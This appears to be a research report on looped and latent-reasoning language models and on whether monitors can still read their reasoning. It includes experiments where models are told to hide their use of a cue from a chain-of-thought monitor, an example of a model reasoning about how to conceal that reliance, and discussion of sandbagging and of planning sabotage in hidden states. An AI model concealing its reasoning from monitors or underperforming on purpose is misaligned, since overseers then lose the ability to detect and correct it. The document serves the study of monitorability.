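OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, meaning it had about an even chance of solving, without written reasoning, a problem that would take a person three minutes. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Across earlier models, the horizon had roughly doubled each year.

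The same tests later proved too easy for GPT-6 Astra. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets, and the curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. Adding ten hypothetical sets of longer problems, and assuming Astra would fail them all, lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. A range of 8 minutes to an hour is plausible, but it depends more on that assumption than on Astra's actual results. Still, Astra clearly improved on GPT-5.5. Without written reasoning, it scored 77% on competition mathematics, up from GPT-5.5's 39%, and 55% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, up from 1%.

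Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI stated that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, depth alone would not have predicted such a jump. Two models of equal depth can differ in how much knowledge they store and how well training has optimized their use of each layer.

A single time horizon also hides large differences between tasks. Astra followed chains of ten lookups without an error, yet it solved only 15% of KenKen puzzles, which are small number grids with arithmetic clues, and its horizon on those was well under a minute. The time a person takes is an imperfect measure of serial reasoning, because a person may spend ten minutes on work that a model can do in parallel or recall from training. To find out whether a model could plan sabotage in its hidden states, a developer would learn more from tasks that resemble such planning than from an average across tasks.

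The result also depends on how researchers obtain the answers. Redwood Research points out that a model told to answer at once may not do its best, and that a model could fail on purpose to hide its abilities. Fine-tuning the model on similar problems might reveal more, but it might also teach the model new skills. Researchers also can't measure no-CoT capability until the model exists, whereas they can know its depth in advance.

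A test that allows only a one-token answer can also miss hidden reasoning that builds up from token to token, as it could in a full-bandwidth transformer or a looped model that shares attention data between loops. Researchers can partly correct for this by adding meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 500, before the model answers. This raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. Filler can also help an ordinary transformer, because the extra positions let it do more work in parallel, so researchers can't infer a model's architecture from such a gain.

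## How well latent reasoning performs at larger scale

Premise 3, that latent-reasoning designs will match or beat written reasoning, combines two claims. Latent computation might let a model reach its answer with fewer written steps, which would leave a monitor with less evidence. It might also let a model do long and difficult work without writing any reasoning, and a monitor would then lose nearly all of its evidence.

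Most of the evidence so far comes from models with fewer than ten billion parameters. In one week of November 2026, three companies announced looped models meant for everyday use, the largest with about 750 billion parameters.

### How Z.ai converted GLM-5

Z.ai, a Chinese company outside the EU code, announced its new flagship model GLM-5.4 on 23 November. The launch post, quoted in Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026), describes looping as a way to get "a deeper network without increasing the parameter count".

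Z.ai built the model by converting the base model of GLM-5, which it had already trained, into a looped model through further training. Maier (2026) reports in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that the company chose this over training from scratch because looped models trained from the start have tended to fall behind ordinary models with the same training budget. McLeish and colleagues had converted much smaller models in the same way.

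GLM-5 has 78 layers, according to SemiAnalysis. In GLM-5.4, the first 26 layers run once, layers 27 to 54 run twice and the last 24 run once, so the effective depth is:

26 + (2 × 28) + 24 = 106 layers

That is 36% more than before, and computation per token should rise by about the same share. The increase is modest, since depth in ordinary transformers would grow that much in about a year and a half without looping, at the rate Redwood Research estimates.

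When trained layers ran twice and the second pass overwrote the hidden states, the numbers in those states grew from pass to pass, and later layers received inputs unlike any they had been trained on. Z.ai added a gate, a small component that controls how much of each pass's result is written into the hidden state for each token. After training, the gate let through all of the second pass's result but only a little of the first's, though it let through more of the first on harder tokens. TMTPost's *实测智谱GLM5.4｜雷霆大思考*, a Chinese hands-on review, compares the process to revising a draft.

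The second problem was memory, since a second full set of attention data takes up a lot of it in a model that accepts a million tokens. GLM-5.4's second pass instead reads the data that the first pass stored, and keeps its own data only for the latest 128 tokens. For a million-token text, this extra data is about one eight-thousandth the size of a full second set.

The base model selects a subset of earlier tokens for each new token to attend to. Z.ai also had the second pass reuse the first pass's selection instead of repeating the search, and reports that this works almost as well.

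Unlike Ouro's memory-saving option, which weakened the text bottleneck, this one appears to leave it intact. According to Maier, the first pass on a new token reads only what first passes stored for earlier tokens. A result from the second pass can therefore return to the start of the loop only if the model writes it as a token. This keeps the longest hidden computation at 106 layers, however long the model runs.

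### The comparison at 30 billion parameters

Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4 is about as intelligent as models with two to three trillion parameters, but its announcement included no benchmark scores for the model. The only controlled results come from a 30-billion-parameter model with the same architecture as the larger base. Z.ai compared versions with and without the loop, giving both the same number of parameters and letting both reason in writing. Maier reports these scores:

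| Test | Without loop | With loop | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 19.17% | 30.42% | 11.25 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.58% | 56.26% | 8.68 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.33% | 47.67% | 7.34 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 71.65% | 75.05% | 3.40 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.20% | 53.47% | 3.27 |

The looped version also wrote 2% to about 15% fewer tokens, mostly because its chains of thought were shorter. Z.ai attributes this to part of the reasoning moving from the text into the loop. Maier considers this plausible but notes that the extra training could have had other effects.

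As TMTPost observes, the loop helped most where the reasoning is longest. That fits the earlier experiments on small models, in which loops improved reasoning much more than knowledge. The 11-point gain on AIME25 amounts to between three and four of the competition's 30 problems, so it is less dramatic than it looks.

The looped version used about 10% more training compute, which may explain some of its advantage. Z.ai ran the test itself, and its baseline was weak. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, with less than a tenth of the parameters, scored 50.3% on the same competition, so Z.ai's test model had evidently received far less training in mathematical reasoning. A loop might add less to a model that already reasons well. Z.ai says it also tested the design at 1, 4 and 750 billion parameters, but published figures only for 30 billion.

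Looping improved the model's answers in this test and, as a side effect, shortened them, but the shorter answers don't offset the extra computation. If the test model repeats the same share of its layers as GLM-5.4, each token takes about 36% more computation. With 2% to 15% fewer tokens, an answer still takes roughly 15% to 33% more computation than it would without the loop.

### Long written reasoning in the flagship

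GLM-5.4 still writes a great deal before it answers. Z.ai acknowledges that the model tends toward "marathon thinking", long stretches of reflection and self-correction that improve accuracy but make answers slower and more expensive. Maier cites early outside programming tests in which GLM-5.4, set to its maximum effort, took about four times as long as a competing model.

TMTPost's reviewer had a similar experience. Asked to design a 3D gym, the model thought for more than ten minutes before producing anything, and spent the extra effort on irrelevant trees and roads. A reconstruction of the Hanging Gardens of Babylon took more than two hours, though the reviewer suspected overloaded servers partly caused the delay. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol finished the same task in under 20 minutes, but the reviewer judged GLM-5.4's gardens the most complete.

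GLM's long written reasoning probably predates the loop. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* reports that the previous model, GLM-5.3, wrote 170 million tokens on a standard set of tests, compared with a median of 72 million for similar models. A count for GLM-5.4 on the same tests would help to show whether the loop has shortened its reasoning. GLM-5.4 can run 106 layers per token, but it still writes out long reasoning on hard tasks.

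Evidence about the quality of GLM-5.4's answers is thin. Z.ai's documentation reports that it beat GLM-5.3 in 51.1% of comparisons, tied in 25.7% and lost in 23.1%, but doesn't name the tasks or explain who judged them. Leiphone's *实测GLM-5.4* rated its city night scene, game controls and video effects above those of GPT-6.2 Astra. Willison asked it to draw a pelican on a bicycle, a test he gives to many models, and got results similar in quality to GLM-5.3's. These tests are small and subjective. GLM-5.4 can also process images, which GLM-5.3 could not, so the loop is only one of several differences between them.

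Z.ai plans to release the weights after what it calls "necessary safety hardening". Outside researchers could then measure the effect of the second pass directly.

### Two smaller models with open weights

SenseTime, another Chinese company outside the EU code, released the weights and code of SenseNova Loop-9B on 17 November. TechNode's *SenseTime releases open-weight Loop-9B model that reuses layers for deeper computation* (2026) describes a model of about nine billion parameters that accepts text and images and can use tools. It has 32 layers and runs the middle ones twice, for a total of 56 layer passes, which implies that 24 layers run twice and eight run once.

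SenseTime says the model is competitive with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open model three times its size, on tests of data analysis and agent work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. SenseTime chose the tests, and the two models differ in training as well as architecture. Even with the loop, SenseTime's model should need only about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 16 billion parameters.

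The American company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini three days later. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the model has 26.4 billion parameters in total and solved 48.2% of the programming tasks in DeepSWE, more than any other open-weight model with under 100 billion parameters.

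| Model | Distinct layers | Layers executed per token | Increase in depth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.4 | 78 | 106 | 36% |
| SenseNova Loop-9B | 32 | 56 | 75% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | 48 | 100% |

Artificial Analysis independently tested Inkling 2 Mini and found that it matched Qwen3.8-27B on an index of several difficult benchmarks, using about 2.8 times less computation (*Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026). An average task cost $0.59 and took 9 minutes, compared with $3.53 and 38 minutes for Qwen.

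Yet the looped model wrote about 38% more, roughly 152,000 tokens per task compared with 110,000. Looping makes each token more powerful, but training also affects how much a model writes, so a looped model can easily write more than one without loops. Some of the saving in computation must come from the mixture-of-experts design, since Qwen3.8-27B uses all its parameters for every token. The price advantage does not extend to every competitor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 28 on the index, against 20 for Inkling 2 Mini, and cost $0.15 per task.

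### Comparisons at equal computation

Scaling studies, which train many models of different sizes to see how performance grows, can separate the effect of looping from these other influences. *SMELT* (2026) points out that most earlier comparisons gave the looped and ordinary models the same number of parameters but let the looped model do more computation, so any gain could come from the extra computation alone. *SMELT* proposes matching all three of total parameters, computation per token and memory for attention data.

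With a mixture-of-experts design, a looped model can roughly match an ordinary one in both parameter count and computation per token. Suppose the ordinary model has 24 layers. The looped model could run 12 layers twice and store twice as many experts in each layer, while using the same number of experts each time the layer runs. Both models would then have about the same number of parameters and execute 24 layers per token.

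Looping makes a layer use the same weights for different stages of the work. A mixture-of-experts layer reduces this weakness because it can send a token to one group of experts on the first pass and to another on the second. *SMELT* cites research that found such layers critical to scaling looped models for this reason. It also cites studies in which looping improved mixture-of-experts models of particular sizes. One of them, LoopMoE, compared models with equal parameters and computation per token, at 3 and 9 billion parameters.

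In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Meta researchers Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data, share of experts in use and number of loops. They used it to choose a loop count for a model trained on the order of a trillion tokens. On reasoning tests, that model matched an ordinary mixture-of-experts model that was about twice its size and trained with the same compute.

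That is better support for premise 3 than Z.ai's comparison, because neither model had extra training compute. The looped model reached the same result with half the parameters, so it saved memory, but it was no better at reasoning for a given amount of training compute. The memory saving matters a great deal to someone who wants to run a model on a laptop, and less to a company with large data centres, although the company also pays for memory.

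The result is compatible with the finding of Schwethelm and colleagues that four loops made the repeated layers worth only about 1.9 times their size. Chen and colleagues' twofold advantage applies to reasoning, while the 1.9 figure comes from predicting ordinary text, much of which depends on stored knowledge. Thinking Machines saw the same split in a research version of its model with an adjustable number of loops, where more loops improved scores on long-text tests but not on tests of factual knowledge.

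*Parcae* (2026) examines how to divide a fixed training budget between loops and data. More loops increase the compute used per token, so the same budget covers fewer tokens. In models with 140 and 370 million parameters, the best choice as the budget grew was to increase both, in proportions that followed a regular curve. If that pattern holds for large models, developers would gradually add both loops and data as they scale up.

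None of these studies directly compares loops with written steps. To test premise 3 fully, a developer would compare more loops with a longer chain of thought, using the same amount of compute to answer questions in each case.

### Whether loops can replace written steps

A rough calculation suggests a limit on how much text a mild loop can replace. If a model writes intermediate steps only to get more sequential layers of computation, GLM-5.4, which runs 106 layers per token instead of 78, could reach the same total with about a quarter fewer tokens (78/106, or 74% as many). Inkling 2 Mini, which runs 48 layers instead of 24, could halve its chain of thought. Z.ai's measured reduction of 2% to 15% is well below the limit for GLM-5.4. Training can shorten reasoning further for other reasons, as it does in ordinary models, but a second or third pass does not supply the thousands of sequential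 steps that a long solution may need.

Thinking Machines found that the chain of thought in its adjustable research model became shorter as the number of loops increased. Without a chain of thought, the model's time horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three.

Looping more than doubled the length of problem the model could solve without writing out its reasoning, but that length was still well under a minute. In ordinary use, by contrast, Inkling 2 Mini wrote an average of 152,000 tokens per task on the Artificial Analysis index. These products still depend on written reasoning for their hardest work.

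More loops could change that, because a model with dozens of useful loops would leave a monitor with much less to read. On a test of serial reasoning, the research model kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as in its training, whereas Ouro's scores fell when it ran more loops than it was trained with. *Parcae*, though, found that the gains from adding loops after training level off along a predictable curve, and do so consistently across model sizes.

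Continuous thoughts have no such limit on depth, because each one adds another full forward pass, so they are the more plausible replacement for written reasoning. But the evidence for them comes from far smaller models. The largest model on which Hao and colleagues tested Coconut had eight billion parameters, about a hundredth of GLM-5.4's total, and it gained little from continuous thoughts. Microsoft's full-bandwidth transformer, with one billion parameters, had better results, but it still writes a token at every step. Companies may have run larger experiments without publishing them.

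The published results therefore support only a limited form of premise 3. They show that a looped model that still reasons in writing can match an ordinary model with two or three times as many parameters. Replacing written reasoning with latent reasoning would require an advance that none of these models has demonstrated.

### Which obstacles remain

Slow sequential training was always a smaller problem for loops than for continuous thoughts, and converting a standard model into a looped one reduces it further. A developer can do most of the training without loops and add them near the end, which is presumably why Z.ai's looped test model needed only about 10% more compute in total. The developer can also convert a model it already has. For continuous thoughts, Microsoft's method of approximating the feedback in three parallel passes removes most of the delay, but it has not yet been shown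 to work in a large model.

Instability has also become easier to manage. Huginn's first two training runs failed, and Ouro's developers had to cut the number of loops from eight to four, but Z.ai's gate kept the hidden states under control in a model of 750 billion parameters. That model makes only two passes, so this does not show that a model of the same size would remain stable with ten or thirty.

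Looped models take extra memory and computation to run, and developers have made more progress on reducing the memory. Sharing attention data between passes removes most of the extra memory, and the survey by Le and colleagues lists other work on compressing that data across loops. Long texts still require a lot of memory. The weights of SenseTime's compressed version of Loop-9B take up 4.9 gigabytes, but the model needs about 15 gigabytes with a context of 256,000 tokens, so the stored context evidently takes up most of the memory.

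Time is harder to save because the second pass cannot start until the first has finished. Developers can limit the delay by looping only some layers and by making the surrounding software more efficient. Z.ai reports up to 200 tokens per second when demand is low and 70 to 80 at peak times, which is fast enough for a commercial service. With dozens of loops, the delay would be much harder to limit.

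Reinforcement learning is the least settled of the four. ByteDance's first attempts with Ouro produced no clear gain, though RLTT later improved Ouro's performance in mathematics. GLM-5.4 and Inkling 2 Mini give every token the same number of passes, which avoids the problems that Ouro's early exits caused for the training software.

That simplicity may not last. According to Maier, Z.ai next plans to give harder tokens more passes. Sina's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026), a reposted promotional article, adds that the company intends to increase model size and loop depth together. If the number of passes again varies by token, Z.ai will have to solve the problem that ByteDance ran into, in a model hundreds of times larger.

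## What monitors can still read in latent-reasoning models

According to premise 5, monitors cannot read latent-reasoning models adequately. Looped models such as Ouro and GLM-5.4 still write a chain of thought, but the text may reveal less if the model does more computation between tokens. Coconut and similar models write no reasoning, so a monitor can examine only their hidden states. Researchers have tested both cases, mostly on small models.

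### How to score a chain of thought

Wang and colleagues used eight tasks from MonitorBench, a collection of monitorability tests. They added a cue to each question, a piece of information that could change the model's answer. In the logic, health, safety, engineering and science tasks, the cue was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the knowledge, preference and legal judgment tasks, it was a condition the model should take into account. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, acted as the monitor, reading the chain of thought and judging whether the tested model had mentioned the cue and relied on it.

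A model may solve a problem by itself even when someone has given it the answer, and then there is nothing for a monitor to catch. Wang and colleagues therefore ran each question several times with the cue and several times without it. Following MonitorBench's method, they used the results to calculate the smallest share of correct answers that the cue must have caused, and compared the monitor's flags with it:

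minimum share = (accuracy with cue − accuracy without cue) / accuracy with cue

score = share of correct answers with the cue that the monitor flags / minimum share

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in all four runs with the cue and in one of four without it. The cue must then have caused at least three quarters of the correct answers. If the monitor flags two of the four runs with the cue, the score is 0.5 / 0.75, or 67%. If it flags three, the score is 100%, which is the maximum.

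This score ignores false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every response would get full marks. This matters less when researchers compare one model at different loop counts, because the same monitor reads all the responses. On the logic task, Qwen3.8-27B and two OpenAI models all agreed in over 90% of cases.

### Ouro at four, six and eight loops

Wang and colleagues tested both reasoning versions of Ouro with four loops (the normal setting), six loops and eight loops. At eight loops, the larger version executes 384 layers per token. In some runs, they told the model to avoid mentioning the cue, and in others they warned it that a monitor would flag any mention. They compared only questions on which the cue had helped at all three loop counts.

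The table gives the scores when the prompt told the model to conceal the cue and the monitor read only the chain of thought.

| Task | Ouro-1.4B, 4 loops | Ouro-1.4B, 8 loops | Ouro-2.6B, 4 loops | Ouro-2.6B, 8 loops |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% | 73.6% | 57.9% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% | 52.2% | 43.8% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% | 47.1% | 43.1% |
| Health | 39.4% | 59.3% | 39.3% | 32.9% |
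| Safety | 10.0% | 9.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Knowledge | 92.2% | 89.1% | 93.9% | 92.0% |
| Preference | 99.1% | 99.1% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| Legal judgment | 93.2% | 94.6% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Average | 63.4% | 57.5% | 64.3% | 59.6% |

The smaller model's score fell by 36 points on logic, 17 on science and 11 on engineering. Most of its other scores changed little, but its health score rose by 20 points. The larger model lost less on logic, science and engineering. Its scores on all three rose slightly between four and six loops, then fell between six and eight.

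When the prompt didn't mention concealment, the average score fell only slightly, from 72.2% to 71.9% in the larger model and from 71.0% to 68.8% in the smaller one. But science scores fell by about 16 points in both models, so extra loops can make text less informative even when the prompt doesn't ask the model to hide anything.

On the logic puzzles, the monitor was missing the smaller model's reliance on the user's guess. Without the guess, the model solved 8.5% of the puzzles at four loops and 13% at eight. With the guess and an instruction to conceal it, the model solved 54% and 49%. Most of its correct answers therefore depended on the guess at both loop counts, but that dependence was acknowledged in its reasoning much less often at eight loops.

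In one puzzle, the model had to match five chapter titles to five students. At four loops, it mentioned the user's guess 22 times and openly considered how to reach the same answer without seeming to rely on it. At six loops, it mentioned the guess six times, mostly to check its own reasoning. At eight loops, it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

#### Possible explanations

Poor performance at eight loops does not seem to explain the result. Although Zhu and colleagues had found that Ouro's score on OlympiadBench fell by almost half between four loops and eight, the models did about as well at eight loops as at four on MonitorBench, both with the cue and without it. Changes in accuracy also did not correlate significantly with changes in the monitorability score.

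Shorter reasoning doesn't explain the decline either. When told to conceal the cue, the smaller model wrote slightly more at eight loops than at four (4,177 tokens on average, compared with 3,745), so a developer who tracked only the length of the reasoning would have seen no warning.

Wang and colleagues do not know what mechanism caused the decline. Eight loops is twice the number used in most of Ouro's training, so the result may not apply to a model trained to run that many. The logic task is also small, with at most 50 puzzles, and the comparison excluded those on which the cue didn't help.

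#### What a monitor gains from the answer

Scores fell less when the monitor could read the model's final response as well as its reasoning. With both available, the smaller model's score on logic dropped from 77.9% to 59.7%, half as much as when the monitor could read only the reasoning.

However, monitors did much worse when they read only the final response than when they read only the chain of thought. For the larger model at four loops, with no instruction to conceal, they averaged 35.9% with the response and 72.2% with the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also reported in December 2025 that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

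More loops sometimes removed the explanation from the response but left it in the chain of thought. On legal judgments with the smaller model, the monitor's score when reading only the response fell from 93.5% at four loops to 31.8% at eight. Its score when reading the chain of thought stayed at almost 100%, so the extra loops made the chain of thought more important to the monitor in this case.

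### Looped models compared with ordinary ones

Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs all 22 of its layers twice, with six ordinary models. Two were similar to it in number of parameters, two in number of distinct layers and two in effective depth.

Without an instruction to conceal the cue, the looped model averaged 81.4%, while the six ordinary models ranged from 66.1% to 76.9%. With that instruction, the looped model averaged 78.8%, and the ordinary models ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. These results count against the idea that a looped model must be harder to monitor than an ordinary one. They don't show that looping helps monitors, because the models also differ in training data and general ability.

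The result matters for products because GLM-5.4, SenseNova Loop-9B and Inkling 2 Mini also use two passes. Two passes may change the text too little for a monitor to notice, or differences in training may matter more. However, a September 2026 post by Kuhn, evhu and Westover, which Wang and colleagues cite, reports that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting.

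Some ordinary models became easier to monitor when told to hide the cue. Qwen3.5-4B's average score rose from 70.3% to 76.9%, and Qwen3.5-2B's on the health task from 34.4% to 84.4%. The models probably revealed the cue by discussing the instruction in their reasoning. Results from models this bad at concealment are weak evidence about what a more capable model could hide.

For written output, premise 5 is too broad. Monitors lose information on some tasks, but not all, when Ouro runs far more loops than usual, particularly if it has been told to conceal something. Monitors worked as well on the looped model closest in design to current products as on its ordinary counterparts.

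### Decoding Coconut and CODI

Coconut and CODI feed hidden states back into the model instead of writing out reasoning steps, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read these hidden states, called continuous thoughts. They used arithmetic problems from GSM8K-Aug, where every model relied on at least some of its continuous thoughts, and left out the logic tasks, where the models rarely relied on them.

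Researchers can convert a continuous thought into token probabilities, the same way the model converts a hidden state when it generates text, and see which tokens are most likely. Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept the ten most likely tokens for each thought.

In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the model has to work out how long she needs for 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The lists that Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded from a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut follow the same steps:

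- The first list includes 3 and 10, and the second has 30 at the top.
- The fourth list includes 5 and 8, and the fifth has 40 at the top.
- The sixth list includes 30 again, and the seventh has 70 at the top.

The researchers wrote a program to look for such patterns in many problems. It starts from the answer and works backwards, checking that the numbers needed for each step appear somewhere before that step's result. Long lists of numbers could match almost any solution by chance, so the researchers also ran the search with solutions taken from other problems. They found a correct solution in the thoughts for up to 65% to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly.

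This is a good result for a model that writes no reasoning, but the search relies on knowing in advance what a correct solution looks like. A monitor checking a model for suspected cheating has no list of the steps the model might be taking.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method that doesn't need the solution in advance. It proposes steps that a thought might contain, then changes the question and checks whether the decoded tokens change as expected. For example, if a thought contains 10 × 3 = 30, changing 3 crosswords to 4 in the question should turn the 30 into 40. The method found and confirmed a line of reasoning for most correct answers, but only for a minority of incorrect ones.

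A failed decoding could therefore serve as a warning that the answer is wrong. But this also means the method works least often when a model has departed from the expected solution, which is when an overseer most needs to know what happened. Misbehaviour doesn't always produce a wrong answer either. A model that copied a leaked answer would be correct, and its thoughts might contain no calculation to find.

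Arithmetic is also easy to decode this way because an intermediate result such as 30 can be a single token. A plan to disable a safeguard doesn't fit in one token, and a list of ten likely tokens might give only a vague idea of it. Coconut and CODI were also trained on written solutions, which may be why their latent thoughts follow the written steps so closely. Training a model's latent reasoning purely with rewards for correct answers would put less pressure on it to follow such steps.

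### How much access the monitor has

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares monitors of written and latent reasoning more directly. The researchers gave models a hint, such as a leaked answer or a belief stated by the user, and tested whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on it. They used mathematics and question-answering tasks and included latent models trained with weak and strong supervision of their thoughts.

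A monitor of a latent model could use a probe on its hidden states or a tool that converts them back into text. The study found that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or latent. One relevant property of the task was how much the correct answer limits the reasoning that could support it. For instance, only a few sensible calculations could lead to the answer to a sum, while many different arguments could support an answer to a general-knowledge question.

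These results concern reliance on hints, which is simpler than planning sabotage. They still weaken premise 5, because they suggest that an overseer can make up for some of the lost text by examining hidden states. Developers can access the hidden states of their own models, and anyone can access those of open-weight models such as Ouro and Loop-9B. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet normally sees only its output, which sometimes omits part of its written reasoning.

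In Google DeepMind's study of DiffusionGemma, Engels and colleagues let only a few likely tokens pass between rounds, and the model's test scores held up. On those tests, at least, the model did not need whatever the tokens left out. This is a stronger kind of evidence than a successful decoding, which can show that a hidden state contains readable information but cannot rule out that the model also uses something else in that state.

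Researchers could try the same experiment on Coconut by replacing each continuous thought with a blend of its ten most likely tokens. If accuracy held up, there would be more reason to think that a monitor was reading all of the useful content. If accuracy fell, the decoded solution would be at best a partial account. For DiffusionGemma itself, the result shows only that the content passed between rounds is readable. It does not explain how the full set of layers works within each round.

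### Could latent models be easier to interpret?

Latent models may have some advantages for researchers who study hidden states. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary model that solves the same problem without writing any steps. That model computes its intermediate results in a single forward pass, where they may appear at many layers and positions. Coconut's intermediate results tend to appear in its thoughts, which come at known positions and in a fixed order, so a researcher knows where to look first.

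Looped models have a similar advantage because they run the same layers in every loop, so a tool that can read the layers' output after one loop has some chance of working after the next. Ouro can also make a prediction after every loop, which lets researchers track how its prediction changes, much as the Brown University researchers did with GPT-2's layers in the Warsaw example. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude from their experiments that current latent reasoning models mostly follow interpretable processes.

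The main objection is that these methods may work less well as models grow. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used GPT-2 Small and a Llama model with about a billion parameters, and gave each model only six thoughts. They cite Liang and Pan (2026), who found intermediate states in latent models on tasks with fewer than three steps, which leaves open what happens on longer tasks. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research expect tools for reading hidden states to become less reliable in larger models.

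That expectation is plausible because a hidden state can hold thousands of times as much information as a token, and a list of ten tokens captures only the part that resembles words. Small models trained on arithmetic may have little else to store. A larger model could use the remaining capacity to store information that doesn't correspond to any word, especially if training rewards it for doing so.

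Nobody has published a large model that depends on continuous thoughts, so there is no comparable published test of one. The evidence on internal states therefore counts against premise 5 for current latent models, on the tasks researchers have tried. It is much weaker evidence about a future model that does a whole day's work in hidden states.

### Better pretraining has a similar effect

OpenAI's researchers have reported that GPT-6 Astra is considerably less monitorable than earlier models, and Wang and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Astra may reason latently by running some of its layers repeatedly, or it may simply be more capable. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so it needs less text to correct them. MonitorBench had already found that more capable models tend to be less monitorable.

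In a November 2026 study, OpenAI examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data generated by other models affect monitorability. The researchers measured monitorability indirectly, using no-CoT capability, which is how well a model can do tasks without writing a chain of thought, and CoT controllability, which is how well it can control what it writes there. If a model can do a harmful task without writing out its reasoning, or can keep incriminating thoughts out of its text, a monitor has less to find.

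The findings for pretraining concern perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average surprise at each token:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_N)]

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p(xₜ) is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, based on the tokens before it. If a model gives the right token a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

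OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without a chain of thought. This is unsurprising, because people often leave out steps when they write. To predict the result after "so the total is", a model has to compute the total in one forward pass. Training on more text, or training a larger model, improves this ability even if the architecture stays the same.

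Some architecture changes also improved reasoning without a chain of thought in OpenAI's study. This supports the concern about latent designs, but only for some changes, and architecture is one of several causes. A developer could avoid looping and still produce a model that needs to write out less of its reasoning than its predecessor.

The effects are hard to separate in practice because looping can lower perplexity, as Schwethelm and colleagues showed in experiments. Part of any gain in no-CoT capability could therefore come from the same improvement a larger ordinary model would bring.

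However, looping seems to have an additional effect. Saunshi and colleagues' looped model beat an ordinary model of the same effective depth on mathematical word problems, even though its perplexity was worse. A direct test would compare looped and ordinary models with equal perplexity and measure what each can do without writing out its reasoning.

#### How quickly perplexity is falling

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, presents evidence for its main argument that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. The post adds that looping can increase this ability further.

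A correlation across successive models cannot establish that perplexity is the cause. Newer models usually have better training data and more reinforcement learning as well as lower perplexity, and some have a different architecture. But if the correlation holds, whatever its cause, developers can use perplexity as an early warning, because they know a base model's perplexity before they begin the training that turns it into a product. draganover asks all leading AI companies to publish how their models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

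OpenAI has also published the log-perplexity of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since about February 2026 it has fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

If no-CoT capability follows perplexity, monitors may become less effective faster than the slow growth in model depth would suggest, and measuring depth would miss most of this change. But OpenAI's perplexity figures come from code, and the same acceleration may not apply to other kinds of text or lead directly to longer hidden plans.

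For premise 5, this means that some of the difficulty of monitoring a looped model may not come from its loops. Better pretraining would reduce the need for written reasoning even if every company rejected the designs published by outside developers, which are said to make the norm moot.

### Reinforcement learning and control over the text

In OpenAI's November study, reinforcement learning and model-generated data could both increase CoT controllability, the second stand-in. A model with high controllability may be able to choose which parts of its reasoning a monitor sees, even if it doesn't need less reasoning. In their concealment test, Wang and colleagues measure a similar ability by telling Ouro to use a cue without mentioning it.

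In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. Larger models had more control, but further training after pretraining reduced it. The November study shows that reinforcement learning can also increase control, so developers have less reason to expect it to keep offsetting the effect of size.

OpenAI calls both of its proxies imperfect. A model that can solve a task without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can control its reasoning may not use that control to mislead anyone. Even so, based on the two proxies together, the researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

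The UK AI Security Institute has reached a similar view from its own tests of leading models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. They call an AI agent monitorable to the extent that an overseer can catch it doing something undesirable from its actions, its reasoning or both. They describe this trend in leading models generally, not specifically in looped ones.

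Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Anwar and colleagues used a reward for informative reasoning to repair shortened chains of thought. The same reward improved monitorability in a model that had learned to evade a monitor and in another trained on artificial documents.

The method also helped with models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. After the training, text monitors and probes were both better at predicting unsafe responses. The method doesn't need a monitor during training, so the model isn't directly trained to fool one.

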